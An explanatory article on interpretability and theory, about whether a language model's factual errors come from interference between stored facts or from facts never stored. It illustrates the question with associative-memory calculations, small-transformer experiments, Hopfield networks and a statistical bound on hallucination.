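# Telling interference errors from missing knowledge when a language model gets a fact wrong

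## How a model stores facts and why a wrong answer has several possible causes

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Training on huge collections of documents adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The weights come to store facts about the world as well as grammar and style, so the model can often answer closed-book questions, which come without documents or a search tool. It also gets many of them wrong, and it states a false birthplace as fluently as a true one. Researchers call these errors hallucinations or confabulations.

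A wrong answer alone does not reveal its cause. The weights may hold the fact, but other stored facts interfere with its retrieval. They may hold no usable trace of it (absent storage), so the model produces a plausible answer of the right type because training favoured answering (learned guessing). Or they may hold the fact, but the question's wording fails to elicit it, even without interference from other facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) point out in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that a missing fact calls for a larger model or more training data, while a stored fact that the model cannot retrieve calls for changes after that training.

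A fact consists of a subject, a relation and an attribute, as in (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). The other definitions use an invented example, (Ilona Tarvasy, born in, Szeged). Suppose Tarvasy is a minor Hungarian physicist mentioned on a handful of web pages, and a far better-known chemist called Ilona Tarnasy came from Debrecen. The chemist is a neighbouring entity, one whose name or internal representation is close to that of the person in the question.

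### From the question to the scores

A language model receives the prompt "The physicist Ilona Tarvasy was born in the city of" and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The surname might become "Tar" and "vasy". Each token gets a vector, and in every layer of the network, attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, small networks inside each layer) add to that vector. Attention heads copy information from one token's position to another, while MLPs work on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position, here the word "of", into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It usually outputs the token with the highest score.

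*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) identifies three steps in how GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models, recall facts. The study used about 1,200 prompts for each model.

The model first builds up a representation of the person at the last token of the name ("vasy"), where MLPs in the early and middle layers add attributes to the vector, such as physics, Hungary, Szeged and perhaps a university. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) splits this into two operations, one that merges the name's tokens into a single combined feature and one that uses the feature to retrieve associated facts from the weights. Geva and colleagues measured how much information the vector had gained by translating it back into vocabulary. Close to half of the top 50 words also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the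 subject. When the researchers switched off ten consecutive early MLPs, that share fell by about 88 per cent; switching off attention instead reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

Information about the relation, from the words "was born in the city of", then reaches the final position before information about the subject does. Cutting the final position off from the words outside the name reduced the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45 per cent. Cutting it off from the name itself, in somewhat later layers, reduced the probability by up to 60 per cent.

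The last step is extraction, in which upper-layer attention heads at the final position read the enriched name and write one attribute there. In 68 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts, the model's eventual answer was the top word in at least one layer's attention output. The heads do select the attribute, since the same word ranked about 1,000th on average in the enriched name vector.

Different models look up facts in different layers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) locates the lookup in early MLP layers for GPT-2 XL and a small LLaMA model, and in early attention layers for Qwen-based models. The separate handling of subject and relation seems more consistent across models. *Beyond Importance* (2026) reports a late attention layer that responds mainly to which subject the prompt names, and an early MLP that responds mainly to the relation. *Understanding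 Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows that even a one-layer, attention-only model can recall facts, with one head for the relation and another for the subject.

Geva and colleagues kept only prompts that the models completed correctly, so their three steps describe successful recall. Yu, Cao and colleagues trace some wrong answers to a failed enrichment step and others to a failed extraction step in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024).

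The model's final scores are sums of contributions from its parts. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) breaks down the final scores of Pythia-2.8b, another open model, into the contributions of individual attention heads. Some heads read the subject and raise the scores of its attributes whatever the question is. With Michael Jordan in the prompt, a "sport" head raises the score of *basketball* even if the prompt asks for his country. Other heads read the relation and raise the scores of many typical answers whatever the subject is. For "has the capital city", these heads raise the scores of many capitals, in a pattern that barely changes from one country to the next. The right answer gets the highest score because several contributions add to it, even if none is enough on its own.

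If the weights supply nothing about Tarvasy, the relation heads still raise the score of Budapest or some other common birthplace, as they usually do. Chughtai and colleagues did not study that case, since they kept only prompts where the right answer ranked in the top ten. They also note that in larger models the relation heads seem to depend somewhat more on the subject. Still, this is the most concrete mechanism available for learned guessing.

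### Keys, crosstalk and margin

The lookup can also be written as an associative memory, which makes interference easy to define. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, do it as follows. Each stored fact $x$ has a key $k_x$, the internal vector with which the model looks up the attribute. (In general the key stands for subject and relation together; they study a single relation, so the subject is enough.) Each possible answer $y$ has an output direction $u_y$. The memory $W$ adds up one product per fact, and the score of answer $y$ for a question with key $k_q$ is

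$$s_y(q) = u_y^\top W k_q = \sum_x \langle u_y, u_{a(x)} \rangle \, \langle k_x, k_q \rangle ,$$

where $a(x)$ is the stored answer of fact $x$ and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors overlap. Suppose for simplicity that the directions of different cities do not overlap. Then the score of Debrecen, when someone asks about the physicist, is a sum over everyone in memory who came from Debrecen, each counted by the overlap between that person's key and hers.

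If all keys were at right angles to each other, every term except her own would be zero. But a space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles, and a model stores far more facts than that, so it stores them in overlapping directions. This is called superposition. Crosstalk, or interference, is the contribution that stored facts other than the one in the question make to an answer's score through these overlaps.

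How large is it? Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, use the rule of thumb that two random directions in $N$ dimensions overlap by about $1/\sqrt{N}$. With 4,096 dimensions that is roughly 0.016, so one random stranger in memory hardly matters. Crosstalk becomes dangerous when very many small leaks add up or when a few keys lie close together. Keys in trained models are anything but random: Kaplan and colleagues made up city-like names and found that their internal vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 to those of real cities, against 0.45 for random identifiers. (Even the identifiers score high, probably because all vectors in a layer have something in common, so the gap is more informative than either number.)

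Their running example is Bergadena, a made-up place name. When a model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of Greece also rises for questions about Milan, in proportion to the overlap between the two keys. The model then misplaces Milan if the margin, which is the score of the correct answer minus the score of its strongest competitor, is negative.

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) argue for a different picture of storage, in which a subject's vector can carry its own attributes, superposed on one another, and the MLP only selects the one the relation calls for. They froze the MLP in small models and gave the subjects new vectors for entirely new facts, and the frozen MLP answered correctly without retraining. An MLP that worked as a lookup table of particular facts could not have done this. Most of their evidence comes from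 one-layer models on artificial data, and real models may well mix the two schemes. If their account holds, the wrong answer most likely to compete with Szeged would be another attribute of Tarvasy, such as the city where she worked. That would still count as crosstalk, since the keys (Tarvasy, worked in) and (Tarvasy, born in) share a subject.

### Two questions about one wrong answer

Explaining a wrong answer requires knowing whether the model stores the correct fact and what produced the wrong answer instead. Much of the literature answers the first question and leaves the reader to assume an answer to the second. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024), for example, separates errors where the model lacks the fact from errors where it gives the right answer under other, similar prompts. The second kind of error shows that something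 kept a stored fact from coming out, but not whether another stored fact was the cause.

Combining the two questions gives four cases, which a toy calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Up to three sources contribute to the cities' scores: the physicist's own fact, which favors Szeged, leakage from the chemist, which favors Debrecen, and a general pattern for birthplaces of Hungarian scientists, which favors Budapest.

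| Case | Szeged: own fact | Debrecen: leak from the chemist | Budapest: general pattern | Answer | Margin | Answer once the chemist's fact is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored, crosstalk | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Debrecen | −0.2 | Szeged |
| Stored, general pattern | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Budapest | −0.1 | Budapest |
| Not stored, crosstalk | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Debrecen | −0.6 | Budapest |
| Not stored, general pattern | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Budapest | −0.5 | Budapest |

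An interference error, in the strict sense, occurs when the model has stored the right fact but crosstalk from another fact outweighs it. Here the weights contain Szeged, but the chemist's key lies close enough to push Debrecen above it. Interference *blocks* a fact if the right answer would return without the rival fact, and checking this requires an intervention on the rival fact or something close to one.

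A general pattern can also override a stored fact. For example, the model may store the physicist's birthplace weakly and have a stronger tendency to answer "Budapest" for Hungarian scientists. The error then doesn't come from facts about another particular person, so deleting the chemist's facts would not correct it.

When the model has not stored a fact, it may answer with a neighbour's attribute instead. In this case it also returns Debrecen, and a reader who notices that Debrecen is the chemist's birthplace could easily conclude that crosstalk had hidden the physicist's birthplace, when the model had never stored it. Deleting the chemist's fact changes the answer to Budapest, which is also wrong. *ALCUNA* (2023) gives some reason to expect such cases. Its experiments used invented entities modelled on real ones, each named with either a random string or the real entity's name with one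 character changed. Models confused the invented entity with the real one more often when the names were similar.

In the remaining case, the model has not stored the fact and guesses from the general pattern, so it answers Budapest and has no trace of Szeged. Models sometimes decline such questions instead. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identifies internal directions that signal whether a model recognises an entity, and shows that pushing on them can make a chat model invent attributes for an unknown entity when it would otherwise have refused to answer. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that such guesses come with finite memory, because a model with limited capacity will tend to accept many false statements if true ones are sparse among the plausible ones.

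In the toy example, the answer shows which source had the most influence on the output, but not whether the model has stored the fact, because the model can answer either Debrecen or Budapest in both cases.

The border between crosstalk and a general pattern is not perfectly sharp. In the associative-memory formula, the pattern "Budapest for Hungarian scientists" could itself be the sum of several hundred small leaks from stored facts about Hungarian scientists who came from Budapest. In practice, if removing one or two stored facts changes the answer, those facts were interfering, but if the answer stays the same whichever of them is removed, it is better described as coming from a pattern.

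### Degrees of storage, and other ways to miss a stored fact

Storage is a matter of degree. Smith and colleagues let the strength of a fact's signal grow with how often its topic appears in the training data, and count the fact as recalled when the signal rises above the floor of interference. In the toy table, a strength of 0.7 for Szeged would exceed the chemist's 0.6, and the physicist's birthplace would come out correctly even with the same neighbour and overlap. A strength of 0.4 is too weak. At 0.05, almost any interference would be stronger, and whether to call such a fact stored is partly a matter of taste.

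Simhi and colleagues also treat knowledge as a spectrum. They label a fact as known if the model gets it right in all six of their attempts and as missing if it never does, and they exclude the facts in between as too hard to diagnose. This is a sensible way to get clean groups, but it leaves out the weakly stored facts, which crosstalk should affect most according to the margin account. Calderon and colleagues use a looser criterion, counting a fact as encoded if the model usually reproduces it when given the text in which it originally appeared.

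A model can also miss a fact for reasons other than crosstalk, such as the direction of the question. A model that has read "Ilona Tarvasy was born in Szeged" may fail on "Which physicist was born in Szeged?" because it learned to look up the city from the person. Calderon and colleagues found that models struggled with such reversed questions but did no worse on them than on direct ones when they only had to pick the answer from a list.

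The rest of the prompt can also cause a wrong answer. In experiments by Simhi and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under a neutral prompt, but named the Arctic fox when instructed to be entirely factual and precise. The weights were the same both times. The experiment did not test whether a neighbouring fact caused the second answer. The recognition directions in *Do I Know This Entity?* can also make a model refuse questions about people it has facts about. A misspelled name can corrupt the key before the lookup begins.

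All of these are recall failures, meaning the model has stored the fact but does not produce it in response to the question. Crosstalk is one of several causes.

### What each cause predicts

Researchers can test a wrong answer in several ways. They can reword the question, sample the answer repeatedly, or offer cues such as the original context or a list of options. They can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a piece of information from the model's internal activations. They can also examine the wrong answer itself, teach the model more facts and check which earlier ones it then gets wrong, or use retrieval augmentation, which adds documents found by a search to the prompt.

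Most of these tests check whether the fact is stored. If it is in the weights, rewording, resampling, cues and probes should all turn up the correct answer, whether crosstalk or something else is blocking it. A failure to find the answer is weaker evidence, because strong enough crosstalk can suppress a stored fact under every wording anyone tries. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), whose own test relies on rewording, concede in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that nobody can verify from outside whether a fact is stored but unretrievable or absent.

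Teaching the model new facts is the most direct test for crosstalk, and Kaplan and colleagues describe what rival explanations predict. If new facts damage old ones by overlapping with them, the damage should be concentrated among entities similar to the new ones. If fine-tuning only teaches the model to answer regardless of what it knows, the names of the new entities should not matter. If the model is running out of capacity, the damage should be widespread and grow with the number of new facts.

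The table lists the predictions for each cause. A dagger (†) marks a prediction that matches that of another cause in the same row, which means the result cannot distinguish between those causes.

| Test | Crosstalk blocks a stored fact | Absent storage with learned guessing | Recall failure without crosstalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Some wordings give the right answer, because wording shifts the key and its overlaps † | No wording does, beyond lucky guesses | Some wordings give the right answer † |
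| Resampling | The right answer appears in some samples †; a particular rival fills most of the others | Samples scatter over plausible answers, or repeat the most common one | The right answer appears in some samples † |
| Cues (original context, list of options) | Accuracy rises † | No gain beyond what the cue gives away | Accuracy rises † |
| Probes | The right answer is readable inside the model † | Nothing readable beyond what the type of question suggests | Readable †, unless the failure comes before the lookup |
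| Identity of the error | An attribute of a neighbouring entity, or another attribute of the same subject † | Usually the most common answer of its type †; a neighbour's attribute if the names are close † | No fixed prediction; often the most common answer † |
| Added facts | More errors when the new keys overlap with the old one, few when they do not | No correct answer to lose, though the guess may move | No dependence on overlap |
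| Retrieved documents | Corrected † | Corrected † | Corrected † |

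## What interference errors look like in theory and in small trained models

Crosstalk can be calculated from a formula, so we can predict how often it should cause a wrong answer, which wrong answer should score highest, and how close the correct answer's score should be. Small models trained on made-up facts show how well these predictions hold once a network has learned its own representations.

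### A memory full of strangers

Take the associative memory from the previous section and assume, as before, that the output directions of different answers are at right angles. The score of answer $y$ for a question with key $k$ is then a sum over the stored facts $j$ whose answer is $y$:

$$s_y(k) = \sum_{j:\, a(j)=y} k_j \cdot k .$$

Every key has length 1, so if the question produces exactly the key the memory uses to store the fact, that fact contributes $k \cdot k = 1$ to the correct answer. Everything else in the sums is crosstalk.

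Suppose the memory holds the birthplaces of 100,000 people, spread evenly over 1,000 cities, and the keys point in random directions in $d$ dimensions. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, two such keys overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Each city's score contains about 100 such overlaps, some positive and some negative, so its noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100/d}$, or about 0.32 when $d$ is 1,000.

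Any one wrong city would have to land more than three standard deviations above zero to reach the correct city's 1. But 999 wrong cities compete, and the largest of about 1,000 draws from a normal distribution typically lies 3.2 standard deviations up, which here comes to about 1.0. The correct city's own score wobbles by 0.32 as well. The contest is close to a coin toss, and the memory gets about 53 per cent of the questions wrong. With 2,000 dimensions the figure falls to about 12 per cent. With 4,000 the noise is 0.16, the strongest wrong city usually reaches only 0.5, and about 0.2 per cent of the answers are wrong. (Smith and colleagues fit a signal-to-noise rule of this general kind to real language models.)

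The wrong city is always one stored for someone else, because the memory can only return cities it has stored. In the 1,000-dimensional memory, the correct city ranks second in about a fifth of the errors, and its median rank is about seventh out of 1,000. If the memory had never stored the fact, the correct city would be no more likely to rank high than any other, and its median rank would be about 500. A high rank for the correct answer is therefore evidence that the fact was stored, at least when all the answers are equally common.

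The winning city's score is the sum of leaks from a hundred people, each around 0.03 and either positive or negative, so deleting any one of those people usually leaves the answer unchanged. The deletion test of the previous section would therefore misclassify this diffuse crosstalk as a general pattern. But a general pattern gives many people the same wrong city, while crosstalk gives each person a more or less random wrong city.

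That contrast no longer holds when some answers are more common than others. Suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 people came from Budapest. The noise in Budapest's score in the 4,000-dimensional memory is then $\sqrt{10{,}000/4{,}000}$, or about 1.6, and Budapest outscores the correct city for roughly a quarter of the people born elsewhere. The memory holds every one of those birthplaces at full strength, but its answers make it look as if it guesses "Budapest" when it doesn't know.

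### One close neighbour

With equally common cities and 4,000 dimensions, facts about unrelated people cause almost no errors. But suppose the key for the chemist Ilona Tarnasy has a cosine of 0.9 with the key for the physicist Ilona Tarvasy. When someone asks about the physicist, Szeged still scores 1 on average, but the chemist's fact alone now gives Debrecen 0.9, which shrinks the expected margin to 0.1. Each score has noise of 0.16, so their difference has noise of 0.22, and Debrecen outscores Szeged in about 33 per cent of cases.

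These errors look different from the ones the crowd causes. When Debrecen wins, it scores about 1.02 on average, Szeged scores about 0.88, and the best of the other cities scores only around 0.5. Szeged is second in more than 99 per cent of such errors. Deleting the chemist's fact restores Szeged as the answer nearly every time, so this is interference in the strict sense.

Extra dimensions help much less here. The memory would need about 108,000 dimensions to bring the neighbour's error rate down to 1 per cent if the cosine stayed at 0.9, though in a larger trained model it may not, since training can push the two keys apart. If the chemist is better known and the memory holds her fact 1.2 times as strongly, Debrecen's expected score is 1.08 and Szeged scores lower about 64 per cent of the time. Adding dimensions then raises the error rate, because Szeged scores higher only when noise reverses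 the order, and extra dimensions reduce the noise.

### How much such a memory can hold

In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) study these memories with random input and output directions, adding up one product per association as in the storage rule above. They prove that if every input has a different output, the memory gets all $N$ associations right as long as $d^2$ exceeds $N$ by some logarithmic factors. A $d \times d$ matrix has $d^2$ weights, so capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of weights. Without superposition, the matrix could hold only $d$ associations.

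Nichani and colleagues note that the capacity of a linear memory may drop to about $d$ if different inputs can share an output. This is because the leaks from everyone born in Budapest, for example, all add to the same answer.

A two-layer MLP with $m$ hidden units does better, with a capacity near $md$. In the construction behind the proof, the network approximates a memory that raises each overlap to a power before adding it up:

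$$F(k) \approx \sum_j u_{a(j)} \, (k_j \cdot k)^p .$$

With $p = 3$, an unrelated item's overlap of 0.03 becomes about 0.00003, which is negligible. The neighbour's overlap of 0.9 becomes 0.73, which widens the margin from 0.1 to 0.27. So a nonlinear memory can retrieve the right item despite close neighbours that would cause errors in a linear one, although a neighbour stored about 1.4 times as strongly as the target would still cause an error.

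Nichani and colleagues also trained memories of both kinds and measured how many associations each could learn with at least 99 per cent accuracy. Capacity grew with $d^2$ and $md$ as predicted, up to a logarithmic factor. In one-layer transformers, which had to find a subject and a relation among filler tokens, the number of stored facts grew in proportion to the total number of parameters. Models with fewer attention weights and more MLP weights could still recall every fact.

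The hand calculation probably overstates the errors of a trained memory. The storage rule corresponds to a single step of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, and further steps could correct some of the leaks. The study also shows that recalling $N$ associations with $M$ possible answers takes at least $N \log_2 M$ bits. For 100,000 people and 1,000 cities that is about a million bits, or one bit for each weight of the $1{,}000 \times 1{,}000$ matrix that got half its answers wrong. That matrix was not obviously too small, but it used its space inefficiently.

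A model that really is too small can also leave facts out. If some facts are much more common than others, the best policy under the bound is to keep the most common ones and drop the rest. A network that did this would be missing facts but have little crosstalk, so lack of room can cause either missing knowledge or interference. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) distinguishes the two by testing a model on made-up facts it was taught and on entities it never saw.

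Nichani and colleagues found another kind of error, caused by incomplete training. They trained a simplified attention model on 16 subjects and 4 relations, with 8 possible answers per relation. The loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the truth, fell at first, then stalled at the value for guessing evenly among the eight answers, and later went to zero. During the stall, the model had learned which answers go with each relation but not which one goes with each subject. If asked for the capital of France, a model in this state would name a random capital. The token vectors in this simplified model were at right angles to one another, so superposition did not cause the error. A transformer with random, overlapping embeddings went through a similar stage.

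### Small transformers with too few dimensions

The keys in the results above are random and fixed. Ravfogel and colleagues instead let a one-layer transformer learn its own vectors, and limited its dimensions to see how it would fail. Their data contain 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. All relations share the same 4,096 attributes, and each relation randomly matches every subject to a different attribute. With 16 relations, there are 65,536 facts, which the model sees as short sequences of subject, relation and attribute.

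With learned vectors, 128 dimensions were enough to recall all 65,536 facts. When the researchers froze the subjects' vectors at their random starting values as a control, the setting Nichani and colleagues studied, the model needed 512. With eight relations, the smallest workable dimension grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects when the vectors were learned. When they were frozen, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects if the MLP's width stayed fixed, and roughly with the square root of that number if the width grew along with the dimension. Both frozen-vector rates are what one would expect from a capacity of $md$.

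To study errors, Ravfogel and colleagues trained models below the required size and sorted the wrong answers into three families. In a gating failure, the model returns the subject's attribute for a different relation. In subject crowding, it returns the right relation's attribute for one of the ten subjects nearest to the one asked about. In attribute crowding, it returns one of the ten attributes nearest to the correct one. The table gives each family's share of the errors.

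| Subject vectors | Dimensions | Accuracy | Gating failure | Subject crowding | Attribute crowding | Median rank of the correct attribute on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 16 | 3% | 41% | 4.6% | 3.7% | 114 |
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% | 3.2% | 2.9% | 36 |
| Learned | 32 | 13% | 81% | 3.0% | 2.7% | 13 |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 3 |
| Learned | 64 | 99% | 70% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2 |
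| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 124 |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 7 |
| Random wrong answer | | | 0.37% | 0.24% | 0.24% | about 2,048 |

Between 24 and 48 dimensions, 84 to 89 per cent of the errors fall into one of the three families. When the model gets a question wrong at 48 dimensions, the correct attribute typically ranks third out of 4,096. On average, the model gives the correct attribute 36 per cent of the total probability and the subject's other attributes 34 per cent between them. A model with no trace of the fact would be unlikely to produce these results.

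The wrong answer is nearly always another attribute of the same subject. This fits the storage scheme that Ravfogel and colleagues propose, in which the MLP can no longer select the right attribute when a subject's sixteen attributes share too few dimensions.

The choice of data makes this failure more likely. Suppose the vector at the point of lookup is the sum of the subject's vector and the relation's. A linear memory then gives each attribute one score for the subject and one for the relation. Every relation uses each attribute exactly once, so the relation's score is the same for all attributes, and the subject's sixteen attributes tie. Only the nonlinear MLP can break the tie, so one would expect a model with limited capacity to make errors here.

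In the data of Nichani and colleagues, each relation has a separate set of answers, so the tie disappears. The subject supports its attributes, the relation supports its answers, and only the correct answer gets support from both. Chughtai and colleagues found a similar split among the attention heads of Pythia. Real relations are only partly separated in this way. "Born in" and "worked in" both take cities, so a model asked where Tarvasy was born could easily return the city where she worked, but it should seldom return her occupation. If gating failures happen in large models, they should be concentrated among relations that share a type of answer.

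The frozen model with 256 dimensions is about as accurate as the learned one with 48, but gating failures make up 39 per cent of its errors, compared with 84 per cent in the learned model. Subject crowding is close to the chance rate. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that the pattern of errors can distinguish their geometric kind of storage from the associative kind. The comparison supports this, but 39 per cent is still about a hundred times the chance rate, so finding some same-subject errors would not show which kind a model uses.

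About 59 per cent of the frozen model's errors fall into none of the families. Yet the correct attribute's median rank is 7 out of 4,096, so the model has clearly stored something about most of these facts. (The match with the seventh place in the hand calculation is partly luck, since the two set-ups differ a good deal.) The most likely explanation is diffuse crosstalk from the many unrelated facts in memory, whose small leaks add up to an answer with no visible connection to the question. If so, a wrong answer that resembles nothing near the subject does not rule out interference.

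In models that had enough dimensions, the researchers edited a subject's vector to swap one attribute for another. The model's answer for that relation changed to match, and its answers for the other relations mostly stayed the same. For the undersized models, they reported which wrong answers came out and how the correct one ranked. They did not test whether interference caused those errors by removing the intruding attribute and checking whether the correct answer returned. It very probably would have, since probability was split so evenly between the two answers, but this is an inference.

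The model with 16 dimensions also shows the limits of such a profile. It answers only 3 per cent of questions correctly, gating failures drop to 41 per cent, and the correct attribute's median rank worsens to 114, which is still far better than chance. A researcher who checked only the top ten answers would not find the correct attribute for most of the errors and might well conclude that the facts were missing.

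### Answers that nobody stored

So far, every wrong answer has been the right answer to some other question. A Hopfield network, an older kind of associative memory that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, can also settle on a pattern that was never stored. Each memory in the network is a pattern of $N$ units that each take the value +1 or −1. Storing patterns shapes an energy function, which assigns a number to every possible state and should have a minimum at each stored pattern. To recall a pattern, the network starts from an incomplete or noisy version of it and flips units as long as this lowers the energy.

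The energy also has minima that are not stored patterns. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) gives the example of a mixture of three random stored patterns, with each unit set by majority vote. The mixture differs from any one pattern only where the other two outvote it, which happens for a quarter of the units, so its overlap with each pattern is $3/4 - 1/4 = 1/2$. The energy is $-N/2$ times the sum of the squared overlaps, which gives $-3N/8$ for the mixture and $-N/2$ for a stored pattern. The mixture is therefore a shallower minimum, but it is still stable. The input to each unit is proportional to the sum of the three patterns at that unit, and the sign of that sum is the majority vote, so no unit flips.

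Physicists call such states spurious minima. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, traces them to interference among the stored patterns and notes that some are combinations of patterns while others look random. Sources differ on when they appear. Mixtures can exist well before overload destroys reliable recall of the stored patterns. The three-pattern mixture needs no overload, and *Mixed memories in Hopfield networks* (2025) gives conditions on how fast the number of patterns may grow with network size for mixtures to be minima. However, Hoover, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy*, write that spurious minima in classical networks start to appear once the memory is over capacity.

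Dense associative memories replace the squared overlap in the energy with a steeper function, which plays a similar role to the exponent $p$ in the MLP memory above. They store far more patterns with less interference but don't eliminate mixtures, which *Mixed memories in Hopfield networks* covers in dense and modern Hopfield models as well as the classical one.

Hoover and colleagues go further and deliberately design an energy function with extra minima. In their network, each stored pattern attracts only states within a fixed radius, and where two or more of these regions overlap, a new minimum can form at the average of their patterns. The network can recall every original exactly and still have extra minima, which at some settings outnumber the originals by orders of magnitude. When the researchers stored compressed versions of 40 photographs, all 40 remained recoverable, and the averages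 decoded into plausible, if often blurry, new images.

Hoover and colleagues compare these "interference minima" to hallucinations, in which a system settles on a state that resembles the stored facts but matches none of them. By their definition, each interference minimum depends on a particular set of stored patterns and disappears if any of them is deleted, so the deletion test applies here too. A query that starts close enough to a stored pattern still recovers it exactly, but one that starts between two patterns may end at their average. A language model that answers correctly under one wording and wrongly under another would be consistent with this account, but also with several others.

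Among trained networks, image generators show the closest thing to spurious minima. Pham trained diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step, on growing sets of pictures. The models copied their training pictures when there were few and produced new ones when there were many. Around the changeover, a small share of the outputs were images that the model generated repeatedly even though they were not in its training set. Larger networks needed larger training sets to reach the changeover, as expected if it happens when a network runs out of capacity to memorize.

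When a language model blends two facts about a birthplace, it will normally name one of the two cities, because it has to pick a token and its vocabulary has no city halfway between Szeged and Debrecen. Nichani and colleagues point to the same difference between their memory, which chooses from a fixed list of outputs, and a Hopfield network, which must reproduce the whole pattern. Blends become possible when the answer has several parts. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) studied citations that a language model wrote from memory and found that, for well-known papers with similar titles, the model combined details of different papers into one that does not exist. The study explains this through merging minima but presents the explanation as a conceptual analogy, not a proof of mechanism.

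### What these settings leave out

In both the calculation and the small transformers, the facts are random and equally frequent. Ravfogel and colleagues chose random facts because they can't be compressed, which makes them the hardest to store. Real facts have regularities that a model can use to save space, and names and professions make some entities much more alike than others. The calculation for dissimilar entities therefore probably matters less for real models than the one for a very similar entity. Experiments by Kaplan and colleagues provide some support for this, since the damage to old facts rose steadily with the overlap between old and new names, while the kind of answer made little difference.

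The toy models also have one layer and mostly one token per entity, whereas in a large model crosstalk could enter at any of the layers that build up a name's representation. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for their storage scheme in five pretrained models of up to about 14 billion parameters. A separate linear map for each relation could often predict the answer's output direction from the subject's internal vector. On one benchmark of facts that the models knew, the maps ranked the correct answer first for 53 to 55 per cent of the facts, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 14 to 18 per cent. This shows that a subject's attributes can be read from its internal vector. The evidence is correlational and covers only facts the models get right, so it leaves open what happens when they get one wrong.

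A more serious gap for diagnosing errors is that the undersized transformers were tested only on facts from their training data, never on subjects they hadn't seen. The experiments show what errors on taught facts look like when a model runs out of space, but not whether errors on untaught facts would look different. The simplified model that names a random capital suggests that some might look similar from the outside.

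Ravfogel and colleagues compare their results to a language model confusing one capital city with another, but leave testing pretrained models to future work. The resemblance is limited because naming Vienna as the capital of Hungary gives the right relation's attribute for the wrong subject. They classify this as subject crowding, which accounted for about 3 per cent of the errors. The dominant error would be more like naming Hungary's largest port when asked for its capital.

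## What an answer looks like when nothing is stored

Language models often answer questions about things that no training document mentioned. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

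### Why true training text still leads to false answers

Kalai and colleagues begin with a model that has just finished pretraining, in which it learns to imitate a huge corpus, and assume that the corpus contains no false statements. They then relate writing true statements to recognising them.

Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible false ones. To set a recognition test, flip a coin for each item. On heads, draw a statement from the distribution of the training text; on tails, pick one from $E$ at random. Any language model can take this test if we accept the statements to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$ and reject the rest. The probability that the model itself writes a false statement then satisfies

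$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta ,$$

where $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is the share of test items it gets wrong and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated it is.

The model can fail the test by accepting false statements. Each of these has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model's chance of writing one of them is at least the share of $E$ that it accepts. The model can also fail by rejecting true statements. Some of the training text then lies below the threshold, and a calibrated model places the same share of its own output there. The difference between the two shares is $\delta$. True statements below the threshold can make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's output, so false ones must make up the rest of that share. Training tends to keep $\delta$ small, because if $\delta$ were large, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold by a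 common factor would improve the model's predictions.

For a birthday there is one right date and 364 wrong ones. If no document gives a person's birthday, a model that doesn't decline to answer can do no better than give each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. The bound then puts its error rate at 99.7 per cent or more, which is about how often a random date is wrong.

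Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such people are with a method of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next observation will be something new is roughly the share of past observations that occurred exactly once. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday it gives only once. About 20 per cent of further statements from the same source would then concern people new to the model. Under the theorem, a perfectly calibrated model almost certainly gets at least 18.0 per cent of such questions wrong, and there is a calibrated model that gets at most 20.1 per cent wrong. (With only 100,000 statements, the correction for sample size would exceed 20 per cent and the theorem would guarantee nothing.)

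The theorem uses facts mentioned once in training only to estimate how many other facts are missing from the training data. It does not claim that models get the once-mentioned facts wrong. The bound would still apply to a model that remembered every training sentence perfectly, so the errors it describes come from facts that were never stored, not from superposition. In a real model, a fact mentioned once may also be missing, or stored so weakly that crosstalk can outweigh it, but the theorem does not cover those cases.

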